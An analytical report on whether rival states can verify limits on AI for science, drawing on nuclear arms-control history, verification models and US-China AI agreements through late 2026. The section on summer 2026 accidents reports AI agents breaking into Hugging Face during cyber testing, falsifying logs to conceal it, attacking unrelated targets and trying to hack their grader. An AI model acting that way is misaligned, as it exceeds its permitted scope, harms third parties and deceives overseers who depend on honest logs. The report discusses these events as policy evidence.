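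The end of New START offers a rough test of the sceptics' argument. If the treaty limited only what neither side wanted, deployed arsenals should stay about the same size without it. Russia says it is keeping to the old limits. But an American official has pointed out that the United States could deploy warheads it has in storage, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks both countries look ready to expand their arsenals. Nine months without the treaty is too short a time to tell, because loading more warheads onto missiles takes time. Even a build-up would not settle the question, because China's growing arsenal gives the United States a separate reason to expand.

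Even if the sceptics are wrong about some treaties, the superpowers repeatedly left weapons unrestricted when at least one of them expected to gain an advantage from them. This suggests that rivals find such advantages hardest to give up. In AI for science, the comparable advantage is faster research.

### How far the nuclear cases can be trusted

The record of arms control is short, and its cases are not independent. Most of the important treaties involved Washington and Moscow, whose negotiators learned from earlier rounds. Seven agreements between the same two rivals are therefore much weaker evidence than seven between different pairs would be. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have many members, but the two superpowers shaped both.

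Historians also choose cases knowing how they ended. The Joint Verification Experiment is well known because a treaty followed, while technical meetings that led to no agreement get little attention. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch episode is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and they advise readers to study how officials reasoned instead of relying on the result. Zaidi and Dafoe also have far better sources for the American side than for the Soviet side. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces papers from Stalin's files, but most cover only the last three months of 1946.

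AI also differs from nuclear technology in ways that may limit what the arms race shows about it. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, while private companies build most advanced AI and sell it throughout the economy. Reactors had little commercial value in the 1940s, so a country accepting controls on them would have given up less than a country restricting AI in its drug industry would today. Nuclear negotiators after August 1945 knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima, whereas AI negotiators disagree about how serious the danger is, and many of the worst accidents they discuss have never happened.

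## Why some technologies can be limited among rivals

The nuclear record suggests that rivals mostly limit weapons they can observe from outside. But that evidence comes largely from two countries and one kind of weapon. Political scientists who compared more countries and technologies have proposed, as a general explanation, that a state may want an arms deal and still refuse the inspections that would make it work.

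### The price of inspection

The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. If two rivals cut their forces equally, the balance between them would stay the same and both would save money, yet states seldom agree to do so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors checking for cheating would also see other things that states want to keep secret. The usual explanation, that each state fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting in enough inspectors.

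In their model, one state could build a weapon and the other watches it. Building in secret costs k and has a probability λ of succeeding in any period. If an attempt has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Success is worth G more to the builder than getting caught. A deal spares both sides the cost of a conflict or an arms race, and the watcher can use that saving, S, to reward the builder for honesty. The builder loses the reward if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if it fails and the watcher notices. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, honesty pays when:

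[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose, with invented figures, that S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. The watcher must detect at least 37.5% of unfinished attempts if a secret programme has a 20% chance of success per period, and about 71% if the chance is 30%. A looser limit needs less checking because cheating on it gains less. Cheating on a ceiling of a hundred warheads, for example, changes the balance of power less than cheating on a total ban. If this lowers G to 20, the required detection rate at a 30% chance of success falls to about 29%.

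Openness also has an upper limit, because inspectors looking for a banned weapon may learn where the other side's defences are weak. Beyond that limit, the watcher would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. If the watcher needs to detect 71% of attempts but the builder can safely allow only enough openness to detect 60%, this transparency-security trade-off makes a deal impossible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race. In the model, the two sides would always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether the builder was complying, however hostile they were and however powerful the weapon.

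That prediction depends on the assumption that conflict always destroys value, so the two sides together would gain from avoiding it. A government that thinks victory in AI would be worth several times as much as any agreement does not share this assumption, and better inspections would not change its mind.

### Palaces, shipyards and missile plants

Iraq's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive UN inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the sites it blocked were nearly all presidential palaces or premises of the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. He had good reason to fear for his security, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction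 as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the war of 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed in Washington and London, but never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident that it would hear of one. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how few weapons and supplies it had. Ministers feared that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

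Early in the INF Treaty talks, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. American experts later devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

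Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This figure shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. It is also hard to measure how severe the trade-off was independently of the result. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than they would weaken the country. The new procedures may have been safer, or Gorbachev may have wanted a treaty enough to overrule the generals.

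Researchers could help to settle such questions by choosing a measure before they look at the outcome. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) are working on the related problem of how to measure the intensity of verification in arms treaties. Vaynman now gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

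### Telling military from civilian use

The trade-off is milder for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) judge technologies by two features, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets while looking if the technology is highly integrated.

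Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases. The table shows one example of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: limits checked by satellite | Warships between the wars: limits checked by ordinary intelligence |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: inspectors admitted to civilian plants | Anti-satellite weapons: no agreement |

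Long-range missiles were once hard to tell apart from civilian rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit these changes, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate. Both probably contributed. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states can make a technology easier to control by changing how they build and deploy it, as well as by improving their sensors.

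Warships have heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lack, so the naval treaties did not need shipyard inspections, which would have revealed other vessels too.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the two activities look the same from outside. States still accepted inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspections for industrial espionage. But they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

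The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it, and by the 1980s satellites served so many military and commercial purposes that inspections seemed too risky. In June 1979, while the satellite talks were making little progress, the same two governments signed SALT II, a further limit on missiles. SALT II never came into force, but hostility alone cannot explain why they could sign an agreement on missiles and not one on anti-satellite weapons.

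Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of many uses and low distinguishability the "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology is subject to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The pattern is impressive, but the same team judged both the technologies and the constraints on negotiators. Only two cases, long-range rockets and early space technology, fall in the most favourable category, and both mainly concern the Cold War superpowers.

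They also put AI in the dead zone, where they expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. This is an extrapolation, because they describe AI as an enabling technology, and their study of weapons and the platforms that carry them excluded technologies that only enable or improve other weapons. Their results therefore suggest that failure is likely but don't show that it is inevitable.

### Where AI for science falls

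AI for science does badly on both tests. A supercomputer modelling a fusion device looks the same from outside as one modelling a warhead. A biological model learns general patterns in proteins or genes, and its developers can decide later whether to use them for medicines or toxins. Switching uses can be as quick as loading different software, whereas a shipyard needs months or years to switch from freighters to battleships.

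AI for science is also highly integrated with other military and commercial work. Lawrence Livermore works on both biosecurity and nuclear weapons, so a foreign inspector who came to check its biological models might learn something about its weapons research. An inspector at a company's data centre might learn about commercial products and military contracts. Biology was becoming more integrated long before modern AI. Vaynman and Volpe class it as a technology with few uses until 1953 and as a widely used one since.

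Even so, some agreements would need little intrusion. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend regulating what states do instead of what they possess. But other states can then respond only after a violation has caused harm, which is a serious weakness if the harm is an epidemic.

A treaty could also put checks where digital work becomes physical. To make a virus from a computer design, someone has to obtain DNA, so the treaty could require gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders. Inspectors at those companies would see trade secrets, but probably few military ones. The nuclear deal with Iran made a similar compromise. Coe and Vaynman point out that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. This left some uncertainty about compliance, but stricter terms might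 have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

Governments can also check some precautions without inspectors. American testers can put dangerous virology questions to a Chinese model that anyone can download, and Chinese testers can do the same with an American model if they can get access. These tests would show whether a public model refuses to answer, but they would not cover the models that a laboratory keeps for its own staff.

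### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they make an exception for superintelligence. They expect building it to require the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They also argue that superintelligence would have no place in the economy until a project to build it succeeded. States could protect other secrets by keeping the computers that run military AI away from those that train superintelligence.

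The equipment needed to train a leading AI model makes the project visible. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips at a site larger than Central Park. A government would struggle to hide that much equipment while pretending to use it for something else.

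Katzke and Futerman's claim is convincing about detecting a project to build superintelligence, but much less so about telling it apart from civilian work. Astra is a commercial product. From outside, a company training its next model and a state trying to build superintelligence might look much the same, and the developers themselves might not know in advance which they were doing. Daley adds that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

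A treaty could limit all training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars. If the great powers had banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, they could have spotted a secret motorised army more easily, but at an enormous cost to their economies. A limit on all large training runs would similarly hold back commercial models and any research that depended on them.

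The size of a training run may also become a less reliable warning sign. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without new training by reasoning for longer when people use it.

### How inspectors might check limits on AI

Daley describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found discrepancies. Each country would get earlier warning of the other's progress, with no cap on what either could build.

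The table compares the main methods for this kind of agreement or a stricter one.

| Method | What it shows | What else it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and registering chips | How much computing power each owner has | How much computing a state could mobilise | Unregistered chips, and how owners use the registered ones |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are and how busy they seem | Little that rivals cannot already see | Scattered sites, and whether the work is training |
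| Data-centre inspection | What equipment is there and how it is connected | Bottlenecks, and which sites support national security | Sites that nobody declared |
| Records of training runs | How large each declared run was | A laboratory's methods and the pace of its experiments | Hidden runs, and progress from better algorithms |
| Chips that produce cryptographic proof of their use | Whether a run stayed within the limit | Little from one report, more from many | Older chips without this feature |

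No single method is enough, so Katzke and Futerman recommend combining several, including outside auditors and whistleblowers. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance, more than the 71% the watcher needed in the earlier example. But real methods are not fully independent, because a state that built a secret site with unregistered chips could escape several at once.

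Daley warns that analysts might work out when a laboratory plans to finish its next model by combining even a short series of reports with information on power use, hiring and publications. Better AI makes such inferences easier. A government also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored reports years later, using tools that do not yet exist.

Daley thinks these pressures could reinforce each other. Fear of spying makes a government restrict what it reports. The restrictions leave more doubt about cheating, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Something similar happened in the debate over a nuclear test ban. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but it was uncertain how practical this would be. Opponents of a ban stressed the worst case, while supporters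 stressed how difficult concealment was and what would happen to a state that got caught.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing each check so that the inspected country can confirm what information left the site. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a major power's intelligence service across a whole agreement. Checks must also be fast, because inspectors can prevent little if they discover a banned training run after someone has copied the finished model.

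### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause in training new frontier models, enforced through hardware. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that are practical for training and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict some operations that training requires. The chips could also be set to run only models that had met safety standards.

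The plan relies on a supply chain with very few companies. One Dutch firm makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, and one German firm makes their precision optics. Governments would still have to find and register existing chips, and verify that owners were not using them for training. Fithian thinks governments could find most of these chips through sales and tax records, since a business that hid $10 million worth of computers from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction.

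This is an attempt to do deliberately what happened to missiles and space rockets by the 1970s. If a chip cannot practically train a model, an inspector who confirms its type does not need to read the owner's code or records. The inspection would reveal less, and a government wanting to break the agreement would first have to make or obtain different chips, which takes much longer than changing software. Of the proposals considered here, this one deals most directly with the trade-off.

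The tools for checking existing chips are unfinished, as Fithian acknowledges, and a ban on new training would not stop people from making progress by using existing models more cleverly. The ban could also be awkward for AI for science, because scientists often train their own models on proteins, materials or weather data. They would need the older chips or an exemption to do this. If a laboratory were exempted to train a protein model, inspectors would have to check that it was not training anything more general.

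The political terms are difficult too. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Beijing might therefore see the plan as a way to preserve an American advantage for ten years, even though the plan would also stop American companies from training better models. The proposal addresses a trust dilemma, since it assumes that both governments already want a pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

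### What the nuclear comparison can and cannot do

Many of these ideas come from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw conclusions about AI. Their usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies are dual-use, strategically important and potentially catastrophic.

The comparison is weakest for the material that inspectors would track. Many writers treat chips as the equivalent of uranium because both are physical and come from a few suppliers, but chips do not emit radiation, so they are harder to detect. A trained model is also a file, and tracking chips would not help once someone had copied it. Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. According to Hatz, he argues that governments could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear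 inspectors have handled before, if they focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

Hatz considers the nuclear comparison useful even where the technologies differ, because it can provide concepts, help identify likely failures and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her sample probably favours that conclusion, because she included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI. Writers who think the comparison is worthless were unlikely to be included.

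Most of the scholars she reviewed reject calling competition in AI as a whole an "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They accept that states may be in an arms race over particular military uses. "Technology race" is a better name for competition in AI for science. The name matters because "arms race" suggests that the remedy is to limit a weapon, but limits on AI would also restrict medicine and energy research.

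*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes two forms of nuclear verification. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear energy programme really is civilian. In the other, arms control, rivals check each other under rules negotiated for each agreement. People who write about AI often switch between the two without noticing. A limit agreed by Washington and Beijing would fall under arms control verification, which has no standard form and can range from intrusive inspections to purely remote monitoring.

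Panda also argues that good verification keeps governments from planning for the worst, which they tend to do when they are unsure what a rival can build. He advises experts to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent for this when it spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor nuclear tests, and negotiators later used these methods in the 1996 test ban treaty. Daley cites this example but warns that AI is changing too fast for a process that slow.

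### Is the obstacle rivalry or checking?

The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, says the biggest obstacle to nuclear agreements was that neither side could verify the other's promises, and that new technology removed this obstacle. Panda says the main obstacles were political. The test ban supports him, since the two sides could detect atmospheric tests years before they agreed to ban them. Coe and Vaynman would reply that the politics are difficult mainly because of the trade-off, which leads each side to reject the inspections that the other side's hawks demand. This may explain many failed negotiations, but it doesn't explain the delay over atmospheric tests, since banning them required no inspectors.

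The two explanations may be combined using their model, with rivalry mattering mostly because it determines how much checking a deal needs. In the earlier example, the watcher had to detect 71% of attempts. If greater hostility raised the value of successful cheating from 30 to 34, the watcher would have to detect 89%. The builder could also safely allow less inspection, because a more hostile watcher would be more likely to exploit what it learned. Saddam feared the inspectors because the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the same inspections would have been much less dangerous to him otherwise.

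If this is right, hostile states can agree on limits that are easy to check, and even friendly states may resist limits that are hard to check. The naval treaties and SALT I fit the first prediction. The American rejection of biological inspections in 2001, when relations with Russia were fairly good, fits the second. So does Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz describes. Ding found that states needed considerable trust to share the more complex safety technologies, because working together on them risks exposing sensitive information.

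However, rivalry can destroy even an agreement that is easy to check. Battleships were still easy to monitor in the mid-1930s because they were large and slow to build, but the naval treaties collapsed after political changes in Germany and Japan. Russia and the United States could still count each other's missile silos when New START expired.

The best evidence on whether rivalry prevents limits on AI would come from offering the United States and China a limit that they could check easily and without exposing secrets. If they still refused, the more likely obstacle would be rivalry itself or the wish for a lead. Nobody has yet demonstrated a way to check compliance like this for advanced AI, so a refusal today could result from those motives or from the difficulty of checking.

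## What rival governments have agreed on AI since 2023

Since 2023, the United States and China have signed declarations at summits, made promises about weapons and agreed to talk about accidents. These agreements are the most direct evidence of what rivals will accept on AI. None of the six in the table is legally binding or includes any means of verification. Nobody has yet offered the two countries a limit on AI that both could check easily.

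| When and where | Parties | What they agreed | Form | Who refused what, and the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and governments should study the risks together | Declaration | China was not part of a separate plan to test new models; no reason given |
| November 2024, Lima | US and China | Humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Official accounts of the meeting | Nobody |
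| February 2025, Paris | About 60 countries, including China | AI should be open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | Declaration | Britain wanted more clarity on governance and more on national security; the US gave no formal reason |
| February 2026, New Delhi | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and Britain | Voluntary cooperation on access to AI, trust in it and its uses | Declaration | The US signed but rejected global governance of AI |
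| September 2026, Washington | US and China | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Separate accounts by each government | Trump would go no further, to preserve American leadership |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | US and China | Humans must be involved in major military decisions, according to Bessent | Spoken remarks | Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI |

### Rivals that signed and allies that refused

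China endorsed the declarations at all three summits, and the United States endorsed two. If rivalry decided who signs, the United States and its allies would usually sign together and China would stay out. At Bletchley Park, both countries endorsed a warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm, with biotechnology among the fields of most concern. In Paris, China signed while the United States and Britain refused. Vance's speech there suggests that the American objection was mainly to regulation. A year later in New Delhi, all three countries signed, although Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

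Governments give up little by signing a non-binding declaration, so a signature is weak evidence of what they would concede. Testing models together demands more, and governments have divided over it along the expected lines. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments without China backed a plan to test new models with the companies that make them. China is also missing from the network of national AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Governments have a security reason to leave a rival out, since tests for dangerous biological knowledge can leak some of that knowledge.

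These declarations mostly mention science as an area where AI can help. The Bletchley signatories listed it among the fields that AI could improve. The New Delhi signatories made the use of AI in science one of their seven themes and welcomed a voluntary network of AI for science institutions. Their declaration deals most directly with AI for science, but it presents it as something to share and sets no precautions for it. The published terms of the two governments' bilateral agreements cover weapons, accidents and AI in general.

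### A promise about nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American export controls, and they agreed on nothing. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Yet in November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and foreign policy.

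Neither side gave up much by making this promise. The United States, Britain and France had already adopted the policy for their own weapons, and American officials had been urging China to do the same. Xi had no obvious reason to want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without his approval.

The promise also doesn't address the subtler danger of officers keeping the final say but relying on AI to warn them of an attack or advise them how to respond. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. No outsider could tell whether a general had weighed such advice or simply approved it.

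### Accidents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' skill at cyberattacks when many of them broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

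Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals, so at least one such accident crossed a border. War on the Rocks also reports that in the spring, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China.

On the weekend of September 19, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for trade talks that included AI. The United States, which was ahead in AI and had more to reveal, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive.

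The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The Chinese account was vaguer. In the passages that War on the Rocks quotes, Beijing said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and prevent its misuse together, and that AI must stay under human control. Those passages mention neither a channel nor a date. But a few days later Beijing called the talks an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

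Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Among the experts who spoke to VOA, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would separate research accidents from deliberate attacks and refer any incident involving nuclear command systems directly to the two leaders.

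Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack took place on July 11–13, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for the first week, when Beijing would have been deciding how to respond.

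The channel was still being set up on November 10, when Bessent said that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* describes the speech similarly and adds that the Shenzhen summit was meant to advance the dialogue.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

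Trump and Xi met on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on military AI, but no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's published remarks are more general. He called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry also recorded Trump asking for cooperation on "super intelligence", but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The White House published no account in the first days after the meeting.

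Bessent also described the military understanding in two different ways. In remarks published by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include an air-defence system's choice of targets. He then spoke only of major military operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. Such a force would lose a lot of speed if a human had to be involved in every decision, but very little if a human only had to decide whether to start a major operation.

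If Beijing accepts Bessent's version, the new promise is wider than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but weaker in form. Neither government has explained how the new promise would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The report of "minimum guardrails" for AI is weaker still. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both had a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He said they "didn't get into the definition". The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement, but it is a shared opinion that leaves both countries free to decide that they already have the minimum.

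It is doubtful whether the promised November exchange took place. Experts expected it around the Shenzhen summit, but no public report of a separate session between officials seems to have appeared by the end of the month. Either government could, however, count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. There is no sign yet of the exchange of testing methods that Bessent said he expected.

### Chips, speeches and the same summit

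Three days before Trump and Xi met on November 19, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

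Both leaders kept the chip dispute out of the talks. Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, nor did China in its account of the meeting, and Xi said only that the two countries should manage their differences and prevent escalation. The summit went ahead despite the rivalry and slightly restrained it, since Trump had put off tougher limits before the trip, telling reporters that "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there".

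Guo Shan, a research economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said this was because American officials were fighting each other over export controls, and the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to".

In his speech to the APEC leaders, Trump ruled out the stronger safety regimes. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not permit rules that destroyed its potential. Yet he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together. The two statements may be compatible if he accepts rules that Washington and Beijing choose for themselves but rejects those of a global body. In the APEC speech he also objected to regulation as such, an objection he could hold even without competition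 from China.

In public, China takes almost the opposite position. In July Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. The offer is easy to make while Trump is certain to refuse it, and China shows no sign of wanting to slow down. In its latest five-year plan, the government tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. That goal relates to AI for science more directly than any of China's agreements with Washington do.

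### A speed limit modelled on SALT

On September 12, Amodei made the most detailed public proposal for going further. He wants AI companies to slow down enough for safety research to keep up, but not stop. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic has accepted. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

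*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece by the policy writer Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, describes four possible levels of coordination with China. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. At the third, the two countries would limit how fast AI may improve itself, on the model of the SALT agreement on missiles. The highest is a full pause.

Sinha's main objection is that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way governments used satellites to count missile silos, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on what goes into training. Compliance with the lowest level would also be hard to check, as it was with the Biological Weapons Convention. But the ban seems the most likely of the four to be considered,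 because neither government would have to give up any research that it admits to wanting.

Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres. Two days later, China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan remarks that the ministry was treating a personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Sputnik publicised the complaints in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’*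 (2026).

The complaint about the lead has some merit. Sinha makes a version of it using a game-theoretic model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader is willing to pause but the country behind races to overtake it. That situation ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, and a shortage of chips does not increase that fear. By Sinha's count, Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip controls would gain time whatever Beijing believes, as Amodei could answer, but they also give Beijing a reason to see every proposal for restraint as another chip control.

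We cannot tell from Beijing's answer how it would respond to a speed limit alone, because the two requests came together. Washington's response was no more favorable. Within about three days Trump had called the fear of AI a "hoax", and he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Neither government made a counter-offer.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) praised the incident hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and turned to American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. An American law of this kind would not need Chinese consent, but it would face the argument Sacks made about Biden's order, that China would not do the same.

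### How the three claims fare

Rivalry has not prevented all agreement on AI. Biden and Xi made their nuclear promise four months after China walked out of arms control talks, and Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel while both were calling for victory in AI. The fair test, however, is whether rivals can reach an effective agreement, and nobody can yet show that any of these agreements has changed what either government does.

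The claim that rivals accept talks and hotlines but not limits fits this record better than it fits the nuclear one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, holds a strong version of it. According to VOA, he told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Stafford and Trager's model gives the same result when the gap is small, because the country behind would rather risk competing than accept limits.

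McGuire may be right about 2026, but the evidence cannot confirm his reason. A government that dislikes regulation at home, doubts the danger or cannot verify what the other side is doing would also agree to nothing more than a hotline. The refusals point to more than one of these reasons. Trump cited American leadership in September and the potential of the technology in November. An exchange of testing methods would be a good test of McGuire's view, because the two countries would be going a step beyond a hotline while still competing as hard as before.

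The military understanding is the one possible exception. It limits how armed forces may use AI but not what they may build. If "any military decisions" is read literally, China and the United States have both agreed to give up some speed in battle, which would be a real sacrifice between rivals. The narrower reading is more likely, since neither military has announced a change.

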